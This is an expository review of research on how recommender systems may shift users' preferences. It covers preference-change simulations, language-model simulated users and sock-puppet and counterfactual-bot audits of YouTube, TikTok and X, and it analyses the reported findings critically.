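| Operant conditioning: people turn towards pleasant surprises and away from unpleasant ones | $\gamma\lvert q_t\rvert(\operatorname{sgn}(q_t)\,v_t-u_t)$ | Her interest grows, collapses and starts again elsewhere |
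| Hedonic adaptation: people return to a baseline | $\gamma(\bar u-u_t)$ | Her taste returns to the baseline $\bar u$ |

The surprise $q_t$ is positive when the simulated user rates an item higher than her past ratings led her to expect. These expectations cause the boom and bust in her interest under operant conditioning. At first each recommendation is better than expected, so her interest grows. Once her expectations catch up, a slightly disappointing item turns her away from that kind of content. The recommender keeps showing her that content, her ratings fall faster than her expectations, and she loses interest altogether.

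The same recommender locks simulated users into one kind of content under mere exposure, locks them in for a while under operant conditioning, and doesn't lock them in under hedonic adaptation.

Combining rules changes the result again. Suppose mere exposure has a strength of 0.1 and hedonic adaptation a strength of 0.01, and the recommender keeps showing the same item. The user's taste will settle 91% of the way from her baseline to that item. If the recommendations then stop having any effect, half of the change will fade in about 69 steps. Researchers who ended their study while the recommender was still running could easily mistake this temporary shift for a permanent one.

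Psychology can narrow the choice of rule but not settle it. In one advertising experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra exposure to a product's design raised its rating by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. When the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase was only 0.03. In another study, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. These effects are real, but they are opposite and come from short experiments. Much of the evidence for operant conditioning comes from animals, and Curmei and colleagues found no reports of the oscillations that their formula produces. They also did not carry out the last step of their proposed method, which is to test each rule on data from a working recommender.

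They also criticise the earlier simulation by Carroll and colleagues for borrowing an economic theory of chosen preferences without discussing whether it applies to people using recommenders. They find it implausible that repeated recommendations could make someone's interest grow without limit, and all three of their own rules keep preferences within bounds. Their objection to unlimited growth applies to the simulation by Jiang and colleagues.

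Under a fourth rule, biased assimilation, recommendations draw people further towards content they are already inclined to like. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) shows that pleasing a single user is then almost trivial, because a recommender can keep showing her any one item she is initially inclined to like. The same policy would be terrible if she satiated instead. Since pleasing her is so easy, the paper focuses on how to avoid changing her, and gives a method for choosing a mix of content that leaves her preferences roughly where they were, as long as the catalogue is varied enough.

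### One line of code

Simulations can also disagree because researchers measure the outcome differently. Winecoff and colleagues compare four studies of filter bubbles, in which people see an increasingly narrow range of content. Two studies attribute the narrowing to the feedback loop between recommender and user. The other two attribute it to users' own preferences, and one of these finds that recommendations can prevent it.

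The studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because they measure different things. Some track how varied one person's choices are over time, while Chaney and colleagues measured how much different people's choices overlap. A recommender could introduce each person to more kinds of content but introduce everyone to the same kinds. One of the four studies measured both and found something like this.

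Winecoff and colleagues also spent months trying to replicate the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, even though the original paper was highly detailed. Chaney and colleagues had paired users by the similarity of their tastes as estimated by the recommender, and these estimates change whenever the recommender is retrained. Winecoff and colleagues initially assumed that the pairing was based on users' true tastes, which never change.

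This changed one line out of hundreds and reversed the conclusion for two standard types of recommender. These recommenders made users' behaviour more alike than ideal recommendations would have with the original pairing, but less alike with the other.

Researchers can reasonably pair users by the recommender's estimate of their tastes or by their true tastes, but the two pairings measure different things. A recommender shows similar things to users it estimates to have similar tastes, so their behaviour will tend to converge even if the estimate is wrong. Users whose tastes really are similar should behave alike when they get ideal recommendations, so if they behave less alike, the recommendations may just be poor. A claim that recommenders "homogenise" users is hard to interpret without knowing which pairs the researchers compared.

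### Users built on language models

Many recent simulators use a language model to play the user. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys papers on language-model agents in recommendation. The share of these papers that used agents as simulated users rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025, while the number of papers roughly tripled. The survey lists calibrating these simulators as an unresolved problem.

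A typical simulated user combines a profile of a person, a memory of what she has seen and done, and a prompt for her next action. *PUB* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds profiles from Amazon reviews and purchases. A program summarises each customer's habits, such as how regularly she buys and in which categories. A language model uses this summary and product descriptions to estimate her Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The model then picks from lists of ten products, each with one she actually chose and nine selected at random.

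Ma and colleagues scored the simulator by dividing the number of products that appeared in both the simulated and the real sequence by the number that appeared in either. The average score was 0.31. If the two sequences are equally long, the model picked the real product a little under half the time, compared with a tenth for random guessing. However, this task is easier than predicting choices on a real page, where a recommender has already removed most of the products that a customer would never consider.

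*Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) compared simulated users with people who held 467 conversations with nine film recommenders and said whether they were satisfied. Each simulated user had a goal, such as finding a film from 2016 with Nicole Kidman and learning its plot and director. In one simulator, a language model decided whether to continue the conversation and wrote the next message. In the other, a more traditional program chose each action from an agenda, and the language model only worded it.

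Each recommender's score was the number of recommendations accepted per turn of conversation. With real users, the average score was about 0.018. The language-model simulator was off by 0.015 on average, and the agenda-based one by 0.107.

None of these tests measured preference change. Ma and colleagues compared sequences of products, Zhao and colleagues compared actions and click rates, and the simulated film viewers kept the same goal throughout a single conversation. Some newer simulators update their profiles as they run, such as DyTA4Rec, which is mentioned in *SR-Agent* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). But the way a profile updates is itself an assumption about how preferences change, even if it is hidden in a prompt or in what the language model has learned about human behaviour. One could test this assumption by giving simulated readers the 50 comics in both orders and checking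 whether daily and less frequent readers differ as they did in the experiment.

Yang and colleagues use a language model more cautiously at Kuaishou. The model simulates a particular user viewing pages of recommendations and flags problems such as too many near-identical products. Any change made to the recommender in response must then pass a replay of past traffic, a check by people and, finally, a live A/B test with real users.

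### Right order, wrong numbers

Researchers who defend simulation often reply that a simulator doesn't need to get the numbers right as long as it ranks recommenders correctly. This can be true. If recommenders A and B have true scores $S_A$ and $S_B$, and the simulator's errors are $e_A$ and $e_B$, it will rank A higher when

$$(S_A-S_B)+(e_A-e_B)>0.$$

A simulator error that affects two recommenders equally cancels out when they are compared. The comparison ranks them wrongly if the simulator inflates the worse recommender's score, relative to the better one's, by more than the true gap between them.

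Bernard and Balog compared simulators' rankings of film recommenders with the ranking by real users' satisfaction. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree and disagree equally often. Tau was 0.366 for the language-model simulator and 0.143 for the agenda-based one, which gave its highest score to the recommender that satisfied the fewest people.

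Even 0.366 overstates how well the language-model simulator ranked the recommenders. According to the published scores, it put 24 of the 36 pairs of recommenders in the right order, put 11 in the wrong order and tied one. But 15 of the 24 correct pairs involve the two versions of ChatCRS, a system based on ChatGPT that real users liked much more than the others. Among the remaining seven recommenders, the simulator got 9 pairs right and 11 wrong, no better than guessing. Some of these seven had almost equal satisfaction scores, so the human ranking is uncertain. But the simulator also put the third-best recommender, with 30% satisfaction, in eighth place.

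Bernard and Balog suggest that the simulator is better suited to comparing versions of the same system, and report only one exception. Their table of scores contains two exceptions among four such pairs of versions, although in both the two versions' simulated scores are very close.

A simulator can also systematically favour one kind of recommender. On the data Ma and colleagues generated, recommenders that rely on similarities between customers generally scored lower than on real data, while those that rely on popularity or on the order of purchases scored higher. Ma and colleagues think this is because they simulated each customer from her own personality, which leaves out much of what customers have in common. Overall performance looked similar on both kinds of data, but simulated data could rank the two kinds of recommender in the wrong order when their real scores are close.

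The risk is greater when the recommenders differ in how they change their users. Curmei and colleagues compared a standard recommender with one that only shows items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved. If tastes are fixed, the standard recommender offers the best trade-off between engagement and variety. If tastes follow the mere-exposure rule, the second recommender does better on both, because it is designed to keep pushing the user towards new tastes.

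The learned model from Carroll and colleagues ranked manipulative policies below penalised ones, where the true gap was large, so simulators may be good enough to screen out the worst policies. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) similarly argues that simulations can catch many problems before deployment, but that success in simulation doesn't show that a recommender will do well in the real world.

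Researchers can make a ranking of recommender policies more credible by repeating the comparison under several rules for how preferences change, such as mere exposure, satiation and hedonic adaptation. If one policy changes users more than another under all of them, the result doesn't depend on choosing the right rule from that list. It could still be wrong if people change in a way that none of the rules describes.

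## How a sock-puppet audit works and what audits have found

In a simulation, researchers know how users' preferences change, but the recommender is usually a simplified version of the ones companies run. A sock-puppet audit tests a company's real recommender with fake accounts. It measures how an account's behaviour affects what the recommender shows it, so none of the audits below measures a change in a person.

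*Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer, 2024) lists five kinds of audit that Christian Sandvig and colleagues distinguished in 2014. Auditors can read a platform's code if the company discloses it, ask users about their experience, send the platform automated queries, pay people to use the platform and report what they see, or create sock puppets.

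Automated queries are easy to run, but the recommendations they get from YouTube's official API are not personalized. Paid participants have personalized feeds, but they also choose what to watch, so if their feeds change, it is hard to tell whether the platform or the person was responsible. Sock puppets avoid this problem because two of them can be identical except for the videos they have watched.

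### Running the puppets

Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, tested how YouTube responds to accounts that watch conspiracy videos. Their procedure is fairly typical:

1. Each puppet opens a private browser window and logs in to YouTube. All the accounts have the same age and location and an unstated gender, so none of these can explain a difference between feeds.
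2. The puppet records its homepage and some search results before it has watched anything.
3. It watches 40 videos that promote one conspiracy theory, for up to 30 minutes each. This history makes it a trained puppet.
4. After each video, it records the homepage and the 20 recommendations in the sidebar next to the video. After every second video it runs five searches, with a 20-minute wait after each, because earlier research had found that one search can affect the next for about 11 minutes.
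5. People label the recorded videos as promoting the theory, debunking it or neither.
6. The researchers compare the feeds at different points, then delete the account's history so that they can use it again.

In a pilot, puppets with identical instructions shared only about 70% of their recommended videos. To account for this variation, Tomlein and colleagues ran ten puppets for each of five conspiracy theories.

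### Measuring a feed

Most audits use one or more of these measures:

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of target content | Items on the topic ÷ all items | 3 of 10 recommendations: 30% |
| Slant or stance | Average of a label between −1 and +1 for each item | 3 items at +1, 1 at −1 and 6 at 0: 0.2 |
| Overlap between feeds | Similarity of two lists of items | Two lists of 10 with 7 in common: 0.7 |
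| Change with depth | Share after following $d$ recommendations ÷ share at the start | 30% after starting from 20%: 1.5 |

*Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat, 2023) uses cosine similarity to measure the overlap between accounts' feeds, so nobody has to label the videos. This measure shows that two feeds differ, but not how they differ.

Tomlein and colleagues' stance score for sidebar recommendations is

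$$\frac{\text{promoting}-\text{debunking}}{\text{all}}.$$

Near the start of training on 9/11 conspiracy theories, 14% of the recommendations promoted the theories, 83% were neutral and the remaining 3% debunked them, for a score of $0.14-0.03=0.11$. After 40 videos, 43% promoted the theories, 56% were neutral and 1% debunked them, for a score of 0.42.

Very different feeds can get the same score. For example, a feed of only cookery and a feed split evenly between conspiracy theories and rebuttals both score 0.

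### Why puppets need a history

Early audits often followed recommendations from video to video or channel to channel without giving the account a history. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues took this approach in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020). About 5% of the paths they traced led from ideologically moderate channels to extreme ones, according to *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022). Such an audit measures how exposure depends on the item a viewer is looking at now, but not on what she watched last month, which matters if a feed is to change someone gradually.

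Ribeiro and colleagues also studied real users' comments and found that many people moved from moderate channels to more extreme ones, but this doesn't show whether recommendations caused the shift.

Le Merrer and colleagues tested how quickly a viewing history affects recommendations. Some of their puppets watched 20 videos from popular children's channels, while others watched random videos from the homepage. The researchers labeled each recommended video by checking whether it was also available on YouTube Kids, a separate service for children. The share of homepage videos not on YouTube Kids started at 93.7% for both groups. It stayed there for the puppets that watched random videos and fell to 41.5% for those that watched children's channels, mostly within the first three videos.

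Other topics seem to take longer. In Tomlein and colleagues' pilot, an effect sometimes appeared after 20 conspiracy videos and sometimes only after 30 or more.

In an audit by Lahsaini and colleagues, watch history didn't substantially affect the type of video YouTube recommended. They gave some accounts a watch history of 70–130 videos on feminism, anti-feminism, medicine or conspiracy theories, and left two with none. The accounts then searched for abortion videos and followed recommendations from there. But they followed only recommendations with "abortion" in the title, and one account per profile is too few to distinguish a small effect from noise.

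### A hundred thousand partisans

The preprint by Haroon and colleagues reports a much larger audit, and Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) published a revised analysis in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They created 100,000 puppets in five groups, from very left to very right. Each puppet watched 100 videos from its group's part of the political spectrum, for 30 seconds each. It then recorded its homepage and followed a trail of 20 "up-next" recommendations from a seed video that the researchers supplied. The audit therefore measures how a political watch history affects what a user sees if they always accept the next recommendation.

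Nobody could label almost 400,000 different videos by hand, so Haroon and colleagues used Twitter. For each video, they found people who had tweeted about it and counted how many prominent left-wing figures ($L$) and right-wing figures ($R$) those people followed:

$$\text{slant}=\frac{R-L}{R+L}.$$

If the count is 17 right-wing figures and 3 left-wing ones, the slant is $(17-3)/20=0.7$, which is classed as very right because it is at least 0.6. The slant describes a video's audience rather than what anyone says in it.

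Training had a clear effect on the homepage. The first recommendation was very left 58.0% of the time for very-left puppets and very right 65.5% of the time for very-right puppets. Across the first eight recommendations, the figures fell to 33.6% and 48.0%. About one in six of the very-left puppets' first recommendations still came from the right half of the spectrum, and about one in twelve of the very-right puppets' first recommendations came from the left.

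The findings on depth are weaker. In the published analysis, very-right puppets' exposure to very-right videos was 1.7 times its starting level after one recommendation and 1.37 times after 20. Haroon and colleagues describe the second figure as a 37% increase over the trail, but the starting level is the mix of seed videos, which the researchers chose. If a fifth of the seeds were very right, as in the preprint, the share rose from 20% to 34% at the first step and fell to about 27% by the twentieth. Recommendations shifted quickly towards the puppet's history and then partly back, rather than becoming steadily more extreme, as "rabbit hole" usually implies.

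The videos did not become much more extreme either. Among the very-right videos that very-right puppets watched, the average slant rose from 0.77 to 0.79, which means the right-wing share of the prominent figures rose from 88.5% to 89.5%. On the very-left side, the left-wing share rose by two percentage points.

In their preprint, Haroon and colleagues reported somewhat larger shifts than in the published version, from which they concluded that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". In the published version, they report no meaningful increase in extremity. Only the preprint reports rising exposure for left-leaning puppets. Both versions list the same number of videos watched, so the differences probably come from the analysis rather than new data.

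Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had put in categories such as alt-right, conspiracy and socialist. Their share of all recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined. About 36% of puppets were recommended at least one such video, close to the third that would result from a constant 2% chance at each of 20 steps. The figure was 40% for very-right puppets and 32% for those trained on centrist videos, so most of the exposure didn't depend on having a partisan history.

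The preprint also tests whether a user could rebalance her own feed. A reinforcement learning program used the slant of the homepage to choose whether to play extra left-wing, centrist or right-wing videos while the user was away. Its reward was highest when the average slant of the homepage was 0. The table shows the homepage before and after 100 extra videos.

| Puppets | Left videos | Centre videos | Right videos |
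|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning, before | 51.2% | 31.9% | 16.9% |
| Left-leaning, after | 37.3% | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| Right-leaning, before | 23.6% | 31.7% | 44.7% |
| Right-leaning, after | 29.2% | 28.4% | 42.4% |

The extra videos doubled the length of each puppet's watch history, but videos from its original side still made up the largest share of its homepage. For right-leaning puppets, the program mainly replaced centrist videos with left-wing ones. The program's reward allows this because a homepage split evenly between the two extremes has an average slant of 0.

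### Changing a puppet's behaviour midway

If a platform follows its users' tastes, its recommendations should change when their behaviour does. Tomlein and colleagues tested this by having their puppets watch 40 debunking videos after the 40 that promoted conspiracy theories. These are the average sidebar scores, where a higher score means more misinformation relative to debunking:

| Theory | Start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
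|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Anti-vaccination | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

Watching conspiracy videos significantly worsened the recommendations only for 9/11 and vaccination. For the moon landing, the recommendations improved, but not significantly. Search results didn't get worse overall. Watching the debunking videos then improved the sidebar recommendations for every theory, and the improvement was significant for all except the moon landing.

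An improved score doesn't always mean less misinformation. The chemtrails sidebar started with a score of 0 and no debunking videos, which means that it contained almost no videos promoting the theory either. By the end, the score had improved to −0.15 and 19% of the recommendations were debunking videos, which implies that the share promoting the theory had risen slightly, to about 4%.

The comparison between the two phases also has a problem, because sidebar recommendations depend partly on the video that is playing. Tomlein and colleagues recorded them next to a conspiracy video at the end of the first phase and next to a debunking video at the end of the second. Some or all of the improvement could have come from the video on screen rather than from the puppet's new history.

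Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, avoided this problem by loading the same video each time they recorded the sidebar. Their puppets first watched 40 videos on one topic (the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right), then repeated one action 40 times to try to get rid of that topic. The audit measures how exposure responds to viewing and to the platform's controls.

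The first phase raised the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations from 2–11% to 20–37%, depending on the topic. The next table shows how well each action then reduced that share.

| Action, repeated 40 times | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage | Topics with a significant fall |
|---|---|---|
| Only refreshing the homepage | +32% | 0 of 4 |
| Opening and disliking recommended videos | −30% | 2 of 4 |
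| Watching politically neutral news | −38% | 2 of 4 |
| Disliking videos already watched | −45% | 2 of 4 |
| Clicking "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 4 of 4 |
| Deleting videos from the watch history | −77% | 3 of 4 |
| Clicking "Not interested" | −88% | 4 of 4 |

Each combination of action and topic had only five puppets, with ten recommendations each, so the order of the middle rows could easily change if the audit were repeated. But "Not interested" is well ahead of most of the other actions. "Don't recommend channel" removed almost all recommendations from the blocked channels, but recommendations from similar channels that the puppet hadn't blocked still made up 16–24% of the homepage.

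None of the actions significantly affected the sidebar. This suggests that the sidebar improvement Tomlein and colleagues saw came largely from the video on screen, although the two audits covered different topics and neutral news isn't the same as debunking.

After a sock puppet watched 40 videos on one topic and then 40 neutral ones, the topic kept more than half of its share of recommendations. In Le Merrer and colleagues' audit, three children's videos were enough to transform the homepage. YouTube's recommendations may therefore adjust faster when an interest appears than when it fades. A proper test would use one topic and record the homepage after every video, both while the account watches that topic and while it watches neutral videos.

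Effective controls help only people who use them. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults and estimated that 44% of adult YouTube users in the country didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Respondents who had used a button to remove unwanted videos rated how well it worked. "Don't recommend channel" got a higher average rating than "Not interested", whereas the sock-puppet audit found that "Not interested" worked better.

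### Two weeks on TikTok

A YouTube puppet that watches a fixed list of videos doesn't respond to what the platform shows it. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) gave their puppets a rule for reacting to each recommendation, so that exposure and behaviour could affect each other over many days. The audit covered the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change and US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison.

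They used 68 new accounts connecting from the United States, in three groups:

- 32 accounts began by finding and watching 25 cooking videos and 25 videos on one side of a polarising topic.
- 32 accounts began with the 25 polarising videos only.
- 4 accounts began with 25 videos from each side of US politics.

After a day's wait, each account spent about an hour a day on TikTok's "For You" feed, for 15 days in the first two groups and 9 in the third. The language model GPT-4.1 classified each video's topic and stance from its description and a transcript of its audio. If a video matched an account's assigned interest, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Accounts in the first two groups did the same with any cooking video. The accounts skipped all other videos after a second or two. On 350 videos the researchers had labelled by hand, the model got the topic right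 at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90%.

"Drift" in this audit means a change in the feed over time. Pecher and colleagues tracked the share of videos matching any of the account's interests, the balance between polarising and cooking videos, and the balance between the two sides of a topic. The last two run from −1 to 1. With $p$ polarising videos and $c$ cooking videos, the balance amounts to

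$$\frac{p-c}{p+c},$$

so 60 political videos and 25 cooking videos would give $35/85\approx0.41$.

In the first group, videos matching the accounts' interests quickly rose to around 70% of the feed, but nearly all of them were about cooking. A second round of 25 polarising videos after the third day barely changed this.

In the second group, the results depended heavily on the topic. Each row of the table covers eight accounts over 15 days.

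| Topic | Videos on the topic | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 |
| Vaccination | 126 | 1 |
| Flat earth | 735 | 6 |
| US politics | 5,117 | 43 |

For the first three topics, cooking came to dominate the feed. In the flat-earth accounts this took about five days. In the politics accounts, cooking settled at about a quarter of the feed and never overtook politics.

Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses the topics most associated with misinformation. The puppets' rule probably also contributed to the pattern, because an account that sees no climate videos but likes every cooking video gives TikTok evidence of an interest in cooking. The rule can't explain the whole pattern, since the politics accounts followed it too and still got politics videos. Popularity doesn't seem to explain it either, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics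 have been used a similar number of times. While preparing their searches, the researchers also found that TikTok often blocked queries about climate change, which is consistent with a deliberate policy.

The smallest counts may be unreliable because the same language model controlled the puppets and labelled the results. These accounts saw thousands of videos, so even a low false-positive rate could account for many of the 126 labelled as vaccination videos.

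Accounts that began with videos by flat-earth believers mostly got more videos from believers, while accounts that began with debunking videos got about eight videos on the topic in 15 days. On vaccination, accounts opposed to vaccines got only about two videos each on the topic. In US politics, left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both got mainly videos from their own side, in similar amounts, and neither feed drifted towards the other side or further into its own.

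The four accounts with an interest in both sides of US politics liked everything political, but their feeds leaned strongly left from early on. The balance moved from about −0.7 to −0.8, which means left-leaning videos rose from 85% to 90% of the political videos whose side the model could identify. The initial imbalance is much larger than this drift, and it is also hard to attribute to the recommender. Pecher and colleagues note that creators may have been posting more left-leaning videos in January 2026, when this part of the audit ran.

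Other audits have found the opposite tilt. Pecher and colleagues cite one from the 2024 presidential race in which TikTok favoured Republican content, even for accounts that started with left-leaning videos. On YouTube, Haroon and colleagues trained about thirty puppets on equal amounts of very-left and very-right video, and the puppets' homepages leaned heavily to the right. These mixed results are not a good basis for saying that recommenders in general favour one side.

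The TikTok audit covers more of the feedback loop than the YouTube ones because the feed affects what the puppet does next. But the researchers fixed the puppet's interests in advance. A real viewer might get bored with politics after 43 videos a day, or become obsessed with it, and either would change the feed in ways this audit can't show.

### When a history backfires

In all the audits so far, training either increased the share of similar content or had little effect on it. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) found a case where training seems to have reduced that share. Parents in Kyrgyzstan had told researchers that YouTube was leading their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. Escher and colleagues created puppets that behaved like children, and people labeled the language of 10,741 videos that YouTube returned or recommended. A puppet that had watched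 a series of Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new account. The results were similar in the capital, where many people speak Russian, and in a village where few do.

Perhaps YouTube responded to the cartoons rather than the language. If most of the popular children's videos in the region are in Russian, an account that looks like a child's will get more Russian videos. A watch history has many features, and the recommender may respond to a different one than the auditors had in mind.

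For the same reason, auditors need to know which labels matter in a given place. When Escher and colleagues repeated the audit in Algeria, a former French colony, YouTube mostly recommended recitations from the Quran rather than videos in French. They decided they couldn't interpret this without knowing more about what worried people there.

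## Separating the recommender's effect from the user's choices

In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, puppets that had watched 100 very-right videos got homepages on which 48% of the first eight recommendations were very right. Whether such a homepage makes a person's viewing more extreme depends on what she would have watched otherwise. Following the recommendations would reduce her viewing of very-right videos if she would have chosen them 70% of the time, and increase it if she would have chosen them 20% of the time. An audit that records only the homepage can't distinguish between these cases.

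Studies of real viewers record what people watch over many months, but not what the platform offered them or what they would have watched without recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combines data from real viewers with sock puppets. Each counterfactual bot is a puppet that has the same viewing history as a real person up to a point and then follows a fixed rule.

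### Four copies of one viewer

The histories came from a panel run by Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, which recorded the websites that 87,988 Americans visited on desktop computers between October 2021 and December 2022. Hosseinmardi and colleagues drew 24,871 histories, each of 120 consecutive videos, from the 4,583 panelists who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos.

Each video received the partisan score of its channel. Scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and higher scores are further right. A video counts as centrist if its score is between −0.08 and 0.08, and as far right if its score is above 0.16.

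The main experiment used 125 histories, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from viewers with a low, medium or high level of far-right viewing. The paper calls these 125 "focal users", but the 93 far-right histories came from at most 90 people, so some people appear more than once. The researchers sorted viewers by their first 60 videos only, because using all 120 would have selected people whose later viewing was also extreme, which would have biased the comparison.

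The experiment then ran as follows:

1. Four logged-in bots watch the first 60 videos of a history. Each bot watches a video for half as long as the real viewer did, up to ten minutes.
2. One of them, the control bot, goes on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person watched.
3. The other three choose their next 60 videos from YouTube's recommendations. One always takes the first video in the sidebar ("up next"), one picks at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
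4. The researchers repeat the experiment up to three times for each history, because YouTube doesn't give identical accounts identical recommendations.

This produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos. The main measure is the difference between what the control bot and a rule-following bot watched after the split:

$$\hat y^{\text{pref}}=y^{\text{control}}-y^{\text{rule}}.$$

If the control bot's videos average 0.20 and the up-next bot's average 0.15, the gap is 0.05. A positive gap means that the up-next bot, which follows only recommendations, watches videos that are less right-wing on average than the real person's. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call this gap the user's preference.

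### Less partisan than the viewer

The gap was positive for all three rules:

| Rule | Estimated gap | Confidence interval | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 | 0.36 |
| Random from sidebar | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 | 0.20 |
| Random from homepage | 0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 | 0.59 |

These estimates are the constant $\alpha$ in a regression,

$$\hat y^{\text{pref}}_t=\alpha+\beta_1t+\beta_2n_C+\beta_3n_R+\beta_4n_{fR},$$

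where $t$ is the number of videos since the split, and the other variables count the centrist, right-wing and far-right videos among the first 60. As written, $\alpha$ is the predicted gap at the start for a history with none of those videos, so it isn't quite an average over viewers.

The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in a viewer's history. Ten more far-right videos among the first 60 increased the predicted gap by 0.02 to 0.03, which is about the size of the up-next estimate.

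Hosseinmardi and colleagues did not find that the gap grew or shrank as the bots watched more videos. The coefficient $\beta_1$, which measures the change in the gap per video, rounds to 0.000 under every rule. A modest trend is still possible, since a change of just under 0.0005 per video would add up to nearly 0.03 over 60 videos.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also checked whether YouTube's recommender responds too strongly when someone watches several far-right videos close together. Earlier research had found that such bursts predict more partisan viewing afterwards, but couldn't establish whether the viewer or the recommender was responsible. In this experiment, real viewers watched more partisan videos after a burst than bots with the same burst in their history. After a burst of two, however, the gap between real viewers and bots that followed the up-next recommendations was indistinguishable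 from zero. The researchers conclude that a burst reflects a change in the viewer's preferences rather than a change in the recommendations.

The results were similar for viewers of far-left content, and when the bots copying the 17 heaviest far-right histories subscribed to their three most visited channels. In the published version, which has the same title, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) give the same estimates and conclude that recommendations play, "if anything, a moderating role".

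### After the viewer changes

In a second experiment, bots copied far-right viewers for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to copying a centrist viewer. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar for both groups was indistinguishable from that of a centrist with no far-right history. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90. The homepage changed more slowly for bots with the longer far-right history.

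The researchers recorded the sidebar while the bots were watching moderate videos, so part of the fast change here probably came from the video on screen. When Liu, Wu and Resnick instead loaded the same video every time, watching neutral news had no significant effect on the sidebar. But if the video on screen were the only cause of the change, the sidebar should have become neutral as soon as the moderate videos began.

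The homepage result suggests a limitation of the main experiment. Each bot had a history of 60 videos before the split, while a real account may have years of viewing and searches. If a longer far-right history keeps more partisan videos on the homepage, the real viewers may have received more partisan recommendations than the bots that copied them.

The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt that this changed the recommendations much, but say they can't rule it out.

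### Preferences shaped before the test

The comparison is narrower than a test of whether recommendations make people more partisan, because no bot shows what a person would have watched without recommendations. The control bot copies what someone watched on YouTube, and that person may have found many of those videos through recommendations. The other bots rely only on recommendations.

Suppose a sidebar contains 27 videos with a score of 0 and three with a score of 0.20. A bot that picks at random will average 0.02, while a viewer who always picks one of the three will average 0.20. The gap of 0.18 counts as her preference, even though YouTube recommended every video she watched. She was selective, but she might have watched something quite different if YouTube hadn't offered those three.

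A viewer's preference may also result from earlier recommendations. For example, her videos might average 0.05 when she starts using YouTube and 0.20 a year later, because recommendations have gradually changed her tastes. If researchers take a history of 120 videos from her only after that change, the control bot might stay at 0.20 while the up-next bot falls to 0.12.

The estimated preference is $0.20-0.12=0.08$, a full standard deviation. By this measure, she has a strong preference of her own for partisan videos, and YouTube is moderating it. But the up-next bot still watches videos 0.07 further right than those she watched a year earlier. Following the recommendations now would make her viewing less partisan, even though earlier recommendations made her more partisan.

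Another viewer might have reached 0.20 because of her family or talk radio. If she then watched the same 120 videos, the experiment would give the same result for both women.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues describe recommendations as moderating compared with users' "own exogenous preferences". "Exogenous" means that the preferences came from outside the system, which the experiment assumes but does not test. This assumption also matters for the study's account of bursts, because earlier recommendations could have caused the change in taste that a burst may well signal.

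Carroll and colleagues faced the same difficulty with logs, so they estimated users' original preferences using a learned model of how preferences change. The bots don't rely on such a model, but they have to start from the viewer's current preferences, which the recommender may already have influenced.

YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and claimed that this reduced viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore apply their findings only to the period after 2019. But people who used YouTube before the change may have kept tastes from that period, so even a viewing history recorded in 2021 could reflect the older recommender.

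Some evidence suggests that such cases are not typical. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies of real viewers in which consumption of radical content didn't increase over time on average, and closely matched what people read and watched elsewhere. If YouTube were moving most people from 0.05 to 0.20, the increase should be visible in those data. However, far-right histories made up only 1.12% of the sample, so an average over everyone could easily miss a change in this group.

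### Fixing the user in advance

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) wrote each simulated user's character before creating the account, so that it would not inherit a real person's past. They ran their audit on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November.

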